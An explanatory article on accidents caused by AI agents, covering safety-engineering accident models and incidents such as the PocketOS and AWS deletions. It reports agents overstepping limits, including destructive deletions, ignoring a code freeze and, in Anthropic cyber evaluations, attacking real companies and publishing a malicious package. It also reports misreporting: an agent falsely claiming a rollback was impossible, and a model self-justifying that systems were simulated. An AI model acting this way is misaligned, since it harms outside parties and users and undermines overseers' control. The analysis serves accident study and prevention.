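# Accidents caused by misoperation of advanced AI systems, and their risks to society and the environment

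## What an AI accident is and how safety engineers explain accidents

An AI accident is unintended harm caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Examples include a medical chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose and a driverless car hitting a pedestrian. If someone uses a chatbot to commit fraud, that is not an accident, because the person intended the harm.

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* divides the risks of the most advanced AI into four domains according to where the threat comes from, and accidents are one of them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, drew up the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

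| Domain | Source of the threat | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious outsiders | Someone exploits a model's abilities to do harm |
| Loss of control | A model's tendency to undermine control | AI systems come to run outside anyone's control, suddenly or as human oversight fades, with no clear way back |
| Accident | Human operating error or a model's misjudgment | A failure in critical infrastructure spreads |
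| Systemic | A poor fit between the technology and institutions | Wide use of AI does damage that no single model's abilities explain |

One definition says accident risks arise from "operational failures, model misjudgments, or improper human operation" where AI systems run safety-critical infrastructure and a single point of failure can set off a catastrophic cascade. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "accident". It excludes an AI system wiping a small firm's customer records, although the same error might black out a city if the system were in a grid control room. Investigating causes requires studying both cases, so the wider sense of any unintended harm is more useful. The definition does helpfully distinguish misoperation, which is human error in configuring, instructing, using or supervising a system, from misjudgment, which is a model's wrong reading of its situation,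 its task or the effects of its actions.

Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for the other three domains (misuse, loss of control and systemic risk) but not for accidents. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and seven areas, from cyber offence to collusion, all within those three domains. The framework's page lists the same seven areas for the current version. Accidents are probably missing because they are hard to test for in a model alone. A tester can check whether a model will help with a weapon, but whether it will cause an accident also depends on which account it runs under, what it is connected to and who is monitoring it.

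### Language models, agents and an invented accident

Many of the AI systems that now act on their own run on a language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to follow instructions. By itself, the model only produces text. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the usual kind, in which ordinary program code, known as scaffolding, connects the model to tools such as a browser, a programming environment or a bank account. The model writes a request to use a tool, the code carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request, until the task is done or something stops it. A mistake that would only produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can therefore cause an agent to take a wrong action. The paper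 mentions an agent with remote access to its user's computer that changed the system in ways nobody had asked for and left the machine unusable.

Suppose a water company uses an agent to tidy the database from which its pumping stations read their settings. The engineer who sets up the agent should let it work on a copy, but an account for the copy takes a week to arrange, so the engineer uses one that can change the live database. A supervisor is supposed to approve every batch of deletions, but after forty harmless batches tells the agent to carry on alone and goes to a meeting. The agent then finds a station that has sent no data for four months, assumes it is closed and deletes its settings. But it is a storm station, which runs only in heavy rain. Two days later it pours, the station's pumps do not start, and sewage runs into the river.

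This accident involved both a human operating error and a misjudgment by the model. With the right account, the agent would have damaged only a copy. If it had interpreted the silence correctly, it would have left the station alone, and a supervisor at the desk might have caught the deletion in time. Such accidents can also overlap with other categories of risk. If the company's staff had been letting approvals lapse for a year, the case would start to resemble the fading oversight that the framework classifies as loss of control. If the company had cut its control room because every competitor was doing so, the case would also involve a systemic risk.

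Only misuse clearly falls outside the definition of an accident, because it involves an intention to harm, not just an intention to break a rule. The engineer knew that using the live account was against procedure, but nobody wanted sewage to enter the river.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into three main categories: misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing something other than what people wanted) and systemic risk. It treats accidents as a "risk amplifier", like competitive pressure, that makes all three worse. It also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which fit no single category. Treating accidents this way is partly reasonable, since "accident" describes how harm comes about more than what is wrong with a machine. But the scheme has no obvious category for an engineer's shortcut or a supervisor's absence, which matter as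 much as the model when tracing an accident from its start.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

For records and statistics, intention is an awkward test, because an outsider often cannot establish it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy states, therefore starts from harm. Under the definitions in OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

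- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of how critical infrastructure is managed and run
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to such harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) also counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards. It defines a more severe class as well, the serious incident, and the corresponding legal term determines what some companies must report.

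By these definitions, the deletion of the storm station's settings was a hazard as soon as it happened. If a technician had noticed the gap and restored the settings before the rain, it would have remained a near miss. The downpour made it an incident on two counts, because it disrupted infrastructure and harmed the environment. Since the same errors could have led to either outcome depending on the weather, near misses are worth studying as closely as disasters.

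The OECD's term "incident" covers more than accidents. Perset and Aranda count intentional misuse as "use", so deliberate fraud qualifies. The effect on the statistics depends on how many recorded incidents involve malice, and an early count found few. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 cases then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. That count may be too high, because it includes a video-game AI that exploited a bug to overpower its human opponents. The database has since passed 1,000 entries, so the proportion may well have changed.

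### "Accident" in machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applies the word "accident" to machine learning. It describes an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The paper sorts the causes by where in the design process things went wrong, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the robot has to guess which stray objects are rubbish and which are belongings, such as a phone. Third, the objective may be right but the robot may learn badly. It might try a wet mop on an electrical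 socket, or take habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Nothing in such a robot has to be broken. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, likewise explains that "accidental" describes harm that nobody intended, and that a system can cause such harm while carrying out its task effectively.

The 2016 account is limited because it deals almost entirely with what happens between a designer and a machine. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared its categories with real cases, including two fatal crashes of partly automated cars, and found that investigators had hardly ever blamed a technical malfunction alone. The causes lay in how people and companies dealt with the machine. The companies should have expected failures, since the cars were in effect being tested in public, but there was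 no adequate protection for when failures happened. An older engineering definition of an accident covers these cases better. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, which applies accident research to failed engineering projects, gives it as an undesired and unplanned, "but not necessarily unexpected", event that results in at least a specified level of loss.

### Three explanations from safety engineering

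Engineers argued about how accidents happen for decades before advanced AI systems existed. An accident model is a general picture of how accidents come about, and *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that a model's assumptions shape how an investigation is carried out and therefore what it finds. The review's early example is Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s, which represents an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, most of which concern the person who made the mistake. An investigator who uses this model will tend to find a careless worker. At the water company, two workers could be blamed in this way, and the inquiry could end quickly.

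**The Swiss cheese model.** The psychologist James Reason shifted attention from the worker to the organisation. In his "Swiss cheese" model, an organisation protects itself with several barriers, each with weaknesses like the holes in a slice of cheese, and harm gets through when the holes line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes two kinds of hole. Active failures are errors and violations by people at the front line, while latent failures are poor management decisions or flawed designs that may have been there for years. One of the crashes that Raji and Dobbe discuss fits this model closely. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida because the software did not distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky. The car did not slow down, the collision warning gave no alert, the emergency brake did not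 engage, and the driver, who could have overridden the system, did nothing. There was a latent failure behind the driver's, because the car checked attention through the steering wheel and this did not keep drivers engaged. At the water company, an investigator using Reason's model would list the barriers (access rules, the agent's own checks, the supervisor's approval, any alarm at the station) and ask why each failed that day. The engineer's shortcut with the live account is an active failure, while the week-long wait is a latent failure that tempted the engineer to take the shortcut and will tempt others.

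**Normal accidents.** In a 1984 book that followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have two properties that together make accidents inevitable, and in that sense "normal". One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot make out at the time. The other is tight coupling, which means that parts depend on each other so closely that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. AHRQ PSNet's entry on *Normal Accidents*, from a US health agency, describes tight coupling in terms of time, as a process that must be completed within a certain period once it starts. A summary of the theory, *Normal Accidents*, traces Three Mile Island to four failures. Pumps stopped, closed valves blocked the backup water supply, a relief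 valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had shut. None of these was a catastrophe on its own, but together they confused the operators while the reactor core overheated. Perrow argued that where the possible damage is great enough, society should abandon such systems, shrink them, or rebuild them with simpler interactions and more slack.

Critics reply that some organisations run complex and tightly coupled systems for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy list features that researchers have found in these "high reliability" organisations, including redundancy, constant training and authority for the people on the spot to decide. Knowing that an accident is inevitable is also of little use to an engineer without knowing when to expect it, since the system may be retired long before then. The two camps can partly agree that,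 over time, a good record makes people complacent and practice drifts away from written procedure, as happened to the supervisor in a single morning after forty harmless batches.

The harm in the water company's case came from an interaction of the kind Perrow describes. Storm stations send no data in dry weather, and the agent treated a long gap in data as a sign that a station had closed. Either arrangement alone might have gone on for years without trouble. The coupling, though, was loose for two days and became tight only when the rain began. Anyone who had looked in those two days would have understood the problem at once and restored the settings. The event is therefore only partly a normal accident, and the easiest lesson to apply from Perrow's theory is to protect this slack by keeping deleted settings recoverable and having stations check, well before they are needed, that they can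 start.

**Inadequate control.** Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. An organisation and its machines form a hierarchy in which each level sets limits on the one below and needs feedback to know whether those limits hold. Every controller, human or software, acts on a model of what it controls. Accidents happen when a necessary limit is missing or not enforced, or when a controller's model is wrong, even if no component fails. The second crash in Raji and Dobbe's paper shows how control can fail at the upper levels. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could have got feedback by reviewing how operators behaved but, in the investigators' words, "rarely did so". The investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture".

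This view suits AI agents well, because an agent is a controller that acts on a picture of the world, and that picture can be wrong even when every part of the software runs as designed. Its drawback is that it can reveal many inadequacies without showing which mattered most. Engineers have also based a method of hazard analysis on it, for use before a system goes into service. For the water company, Leveson would start with the limit that should have held, which is that no station in service may lose its settings. The agent had a wrong picture of the station, and the supervisor probably misunderstood what the agent was doing, if the supervisor believed that it was working on a copy. Nobody received a signal that a live station could no longer start. Someone higher up had also approved a rule about accounts without finding out whether engineers could follow it and still get their work done.

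## Mistakes in setting up and instructing AI agents

The water company's trouble began with an account that could do more than the job required. Real agents can easily have too much access too, because an agent usually works with the access of the person who starts it. A coding agent on a developer's computer runs under the developer's account, so it can open the same files and run the same commands as the developer. Some of those files may contain tokens, which are strings of characters that programs use as passwords. An online service that receives a valid token cannot tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent it.

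A routine task can then become a destructive one in five steps:

1. The agent starts a harmless job with access that goes far beyond it.
2. It meets an obstacle, such as a login that fails.
3. Its instructions cover the result but not the means, so it picks a remedy itself.
4. The remedy is drastic, and neither a person nor a program asks for confirmation before it takes effect.
5. The deletion reaches the backups too, or nobody can get at them in time.

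When an AI agent takes a drastic step to fix a problem, that step would often have been sensible in a different system. Software teams keep a test system, called staging, which resembles the live system, called production, but serves no customers. If something in staging breaks, deleting and rebuilding it may well be the quickest repair. Running the same command in production can erase a company's records.

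### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. A day later, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

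The agent was doing a routine job in staging when it found credentials that did not match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the job, then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands. The API required no confirmation, and the volume, which held the production database, was deleted in nine seconds. The backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, a list of cases from an accountants' professional body, adds that Crane was watching the agent at the time and could do nothing, a detail missing from Crane's own account.

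On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

Retellings often mention a 30-hour outage. One is OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, with an AI-written summary. The figure comes from Crane, who wrote that 30 hours had passed and Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. By then the customers were working again from the old copy, with large gaps. Crane does not say how long the outage lasted. The entry also records "significant data loss", though Railway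 later recovered the database. It is still right to class the event as an incident and not just a hazard, since the rental firms had already lost a Saturday to it.

Reports also differ on which credential the agent used. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. That is almost certainly a mistake, because both first-hand accounts describe a Railway token. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) calls it a "long-lived account-scoped token" that the agent found on a developer's machine. The two descriptions are compatible, because one covers the token's purpose and the other its reach.

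Crane and Railway do disagree about other things. Railway's fullest reply is Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Point | Crane's account | Railway's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The token's reach | Every Railway token has full control, and the company gave no warning of this | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious |
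| Deletion through the API | Nothing stood between a valid request and total loss | The API worked as scripts expected, although the same deletion on the website took 48 hours to become final |
| Backups | They sat in the same volume and went with it | They looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site |
| Data | Three months of records missing | All of it recovered |

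Railway is right that Crane could have had a narrower token, but it might not have saved the database. The three kinds of token that Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work: across a whole account, in one workspace, or in one project and even one environment within it. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for a fourth method, meant for outside apps that act for a user. A token for changing production domains has to work in production, so it might also have been able to delete production storage. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, and believed PocketOS had one.

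Railway's defence of its API helps explain why such accidents happen. The API had always immediately carried out commands that a company's automated scripts sent with a valid token. That was reasonable when a person decided what to delete while writing the script, and colleagues could read the script before it ran. An agent chooses the command while it is running. Abdelwahab writes that the agent works from an interpretation of the task, "and that interpretation can drift". An interface that was fairly safe for scripts therefore became dangerous when agents used it, although nobody had changed it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted companys entire database* interprets the company's reply as an admission of some blame.

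Crane and Railway both have interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who build with agents. But they agree on the main sequence of events, including that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

### Amazon and the question of user error

The best-known dispute about blame concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, failed in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption had lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. Its story, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

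The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the newspaper's account, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee spoke of at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable". One of them involved a different tool, Amazon Q Developer.

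Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It stressed that the event was small, with one service down in one of 39 regions and no customer inquiries. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that the region was in mainland China and that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

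The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no length, and its reply does not describe what Kiro did. The Financial Times includes the broad permissions in its report. The accounts conflict more directly over the other outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder quotes it as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if the event hit an internal system, but Amazon has kept its review of the December outage internal, and outsiders cannot check much of this.

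If both accounts of the December outage are accurate, it happened only because Kiro had a broad role and chose to delete the environment. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Evidence that the user made an error is therefore not evidence that the AI system made none.

Amazon's strongest argument is that the same thing could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". The role's permissions did allow this, but the argument ignores how likely each user of the role was to do it. An engineer might hold the same permissions for years without deleting a live environment to solve a problem. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures that would allow a comparison.

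The Decoder argues that Amazon's decision to add safeguards only afterwards "sits uneasily" with its claim of user error. This doesn't necessarily follow, since a company that blamed an engineer's excessive access would also introduce peer review, as Amazon did.

The word "user" is more open to objection, because Amazon employed the engineer, built Kiro, set up the role and made the rules on approval. One engineer may have made the mistake, but Amazon was responsible for almost everything that turned it into an outage. Kiro requests authorisation by default, so either someone had switched off the request, which would be a configuration error, or someone approved the deletion, which would be a failure of supervision. Amazon's statements do not establish which happened.

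Amazon's label has one practical merit, since it points to something a company can fix quickly. Blaming the AI can end an inquiry just as early as blaming the engineer. But if the record contains only the misconfigured role, the people who build and use Kiro learn nothing about how readily it will delete a live environment. It is more useful to ask what each party could have changed: the engineer's role, the tool's behaviour and defaults, and the employer's rule on second approvals.

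The agents at Amazon and PocketOS also got their excess access in different ways. According to the Financial Times, AWS routinely gave Kiro the operator's permissions. Nobody at PocketOS gave the agent the Railway token, but it was stored where the agent could find it. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its current task needs. For an agent, this limit has to cover every credential it could find, as well as the account it starts with.

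### Instructions that leave out the limits

People rarely spell out what a task must not destroy, because another person would know. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. Crane mentions a Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles and lost a dissertation, an operating system and personal files. An agent can also do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a September 2026 case in which a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

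Written limits help only if they cover the right actions. The PocketOS agent had a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code. The agent deleted the database through Railway's API, without using git, so the rule did not literally apply. An engineer would have understood that it also ruled out deleting a database, and the agent interpreted it that way in its own explanation, which Crane calls a confession.

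That explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes such a text afterwards, in answer to a question, and an angry question is likely to produce an apology. Some of its claims are still worth checking against the session's log. According to the explanation, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and did not check the volume or read Railway's documentation. If that is accurate, the agent also misjudged which system it was changing.

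Agents have also acted against clear instructions. In an earlier case that Vanlightly recounts, an agent from the software company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. Lemkin had told it not to touch anything. Crane cites a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", after which the agent acknowledged the order and ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in a mode that should have restricted the agent. Experts have had such accidents too. ICAEW's list includes Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, whose emails an agent deleted in February 2026.

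These cases suggest that permissions matter more than the wording of instructions, because another program enforces a permission, whereas the model only takes an instruction into account. Crane similarly calls the standing instructions that a vendor gives its agent "advisory, not enforcing". The cases cannot show how often clear instructions fail, because agents that leave production alone when told to don't make the news. But a company that could lose its whole database has good reason not to rely on instructions, even if they rarely fail.

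### Backups within reach of the same mistake

Crane's sharpest complaint was that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the deletion passed from the volume to its backups and made them look unavailable, but the data survived. Its survival matters a great deal for PocketOS's final losses, but it did very little for the rental firms that Saturday, when they needed their bookings and nobody could supply them. A backup prevents this kind of harm only if the people affected can restore it in time.

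Operators also have to know when a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, is available. After deleting Lemkin's database, Replit's agent told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. An agent that has misjudged a deletion is unreliable for advice on whether the data can be recovered.

A failed backup is also the best-established part of a Swedish case from October 2026, in which the role of AI is doubtful. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised a report by the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources claimed that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown", but its programme director later blamed human error and a backup that had not worked. *AI Agent Blamed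 for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that this did not rule out AI involvement. Giving an agent free access to a server would also be a human error.

TV4 later took a firmer position. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. Only Aftonbladet's unnamed sources contradict this, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that no report explained what the supposed agent was doing on the server. The case should therefore not count as an AI accident unless better evidence appears. TV4 has confirmed that the edited season was lost but the raw footage survived, and that the premiere, planned for 22 November, would move to 2027 while the production company re-edited the whole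 season.

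## When the model misjudges its situation

On 28 July 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped the live database of a small website while repairing it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* quotes the start of the developer's Reddit post about the accident. The developer had heard a lot about Claude Code and decided to try it, and ten minutes later the data was gone. Weaker models had helped build the same site and had never done this.

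Antipov (2026) retells the rest of the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool for changing how a database is organised. Prisma does some of its work in a "shadow" database, a scratch area that it empties first. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from outdated files. This affected all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

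As at PocketOS, the developer had left the agent with access to the production database. The agent made the misjudgment, but exactly what it got wrong is uncertain. It may have mistaken the live database for a test one, according to Antipov's headline, or it may have identified the database correctly but failed to predict that Prisma would empty it. The agent responded well afterward by stopping, checking what had happened and telling the developer that it had destroyed the database.

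In this case the agent misread the state of the world, but an agent can also misread what its user wants or permits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) identifies the form as an invented tip to the police. A model can make this mistake even when it knows exactly what the website is. A third error is to persist with a task despite signs of harm. During a test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its next step would be an attack if the internet it was using was real. It then dismissed this possibility and pursued the plan for more than a thousand further actions.

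### Four exercises that reached real organisations

That test was one of four in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can attack computers, partly to decide which safeguards they need before release. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model is given a fictional scenario in which it must break into a simulated machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The same outside partner, Irregular, built all four exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't list the systems that belonged to the exercise, and the models ran without the safeguards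 that block cyberattacks in released versions.

Anthropic found three of the incidents in July 2026, while reviewing 141,006 test runs, and the fourth in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four. A later search of about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) found nothing else as serious.

In the earliest incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which left the exercise impossible to solve. The model recognised this and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. Meanwhile, it searched more widely, found a machine belonging to an unrelated organisation and mistook it for part of the exercise. It gained control of the machine, collected more passwords, changed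 settings and read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text.

Claude Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions attacking its fictional target without success when it came across a real company with almost the same name. It mistakenly attacked the real company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses, read private data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. It wrote in its reasoning that these were real users. The attack ended when the company's system stopped responding. In July, Anthropic said this incident had the most serious impact of the three it then knew about.

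The third model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. The model tested at length whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets. It broke into one organisation's systems, downloaded files and left a remote-control script behind. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

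Mythos 5 tried to capture its flag by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the session trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to get into a security company's live database. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

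Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them. This limited the damage, but the model was not responsible for that, since anyone could have installed the package during that time. Nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how its models look. However, it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. There is also some outside confirmation of the upload, as Hakan (2026), in the journalist's newsletter *Edition 14*, credits an outsider with correctly identifying the package.

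### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic uses two terms for what went wrong in the models. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify what the model is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

Opus 4.7 acted recklessly even though it had understood that the company was real. It assumed the company was a fair target because the names matched and the company could be reached from the exercise. When researchers re-ran key moments, its reasoning considered who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of cases. When they interrupted it to ask whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. But when they then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

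Mythos 5 is Anthropic's main example of biased reasoning. Early in the run, it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but decided that the internet was simulated. It decided this partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for its connections, although they were genuine, and partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A model's training text ends before the model is used, so the true date can look invented. Later, when security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

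To measure the bias, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. This gap overstates the bias. The copies were asked directly whether each result looked real, while the original model had to raise the question on its own. The copies also didn't see the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access, so some of the difference may come from the original model trusting its prompt.

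A second experiment is more convincing because the prompt stayed the same. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to the upload, it said they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

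It is harder to tell whether the model was also misleading its testers. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one tool gave a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce false explanations, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and none of the four models tried to hide what it had done.

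Anthropic has not found a single cause for the bias, but two features of its training may partly explain it. Many training tasks really are simulated, so a model may learn to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was fake, and it was right about that. Anthropic had also prepared tasks that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It left these out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version trained on a wider set of such tasks later showed less biased reasoning.

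### Changing the evidence

To find out what might have stopped the models, researchers restarted them from chosen points in the transcripts, changed what the models saw and counted what they did next.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | It said far more often that the target might be real (88% instead of 11% at one point), but acted much as before |
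| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder had just appeared, and 40% if it had appeared three turns earlier |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced with a fictional one | It never stopped within ten actions, compared with 5.5% of the time when the name was unchanged |
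| Research model | Its reasoning made to begin by stating that the target was real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged with the real site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | It engaged in 23% of runs, and in nearly all of these it only read data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never engaged |

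The results for Opus 4.7 fit its original error. It had already identified the company as real, so more proof made no difference, but information about permission did. Mythos 5 is more worrying because strong hints changed what it said but hardly changed what it did. Only an unmistakable statement worked. The scope reminder also lost much of its effect within three turns, which matters for runs of more than a thousand actions. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a plan mainly because it has already started.

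The research model originally stopped without help, but the re-runs suggest that this was partly luck. From the point where it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might still have stopped later, but this experiment can't show how much later. When researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

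A weakness of these experiments is that a model restarted halfway through a transcript inherits the bad decisions made before that point and may simply continue in the same way. Anthropic therefore also built new exercises, on a simulated internet, that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

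Anthropic warns against reading these rates as forecasts. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real work gives a model an impossible task and unclear permission. The newer models also took harmful actions only after saying that the environment was simulated, and this time they were correct. If they could tell it was a simulation, their conduct is less alarming than the rates make it seem.

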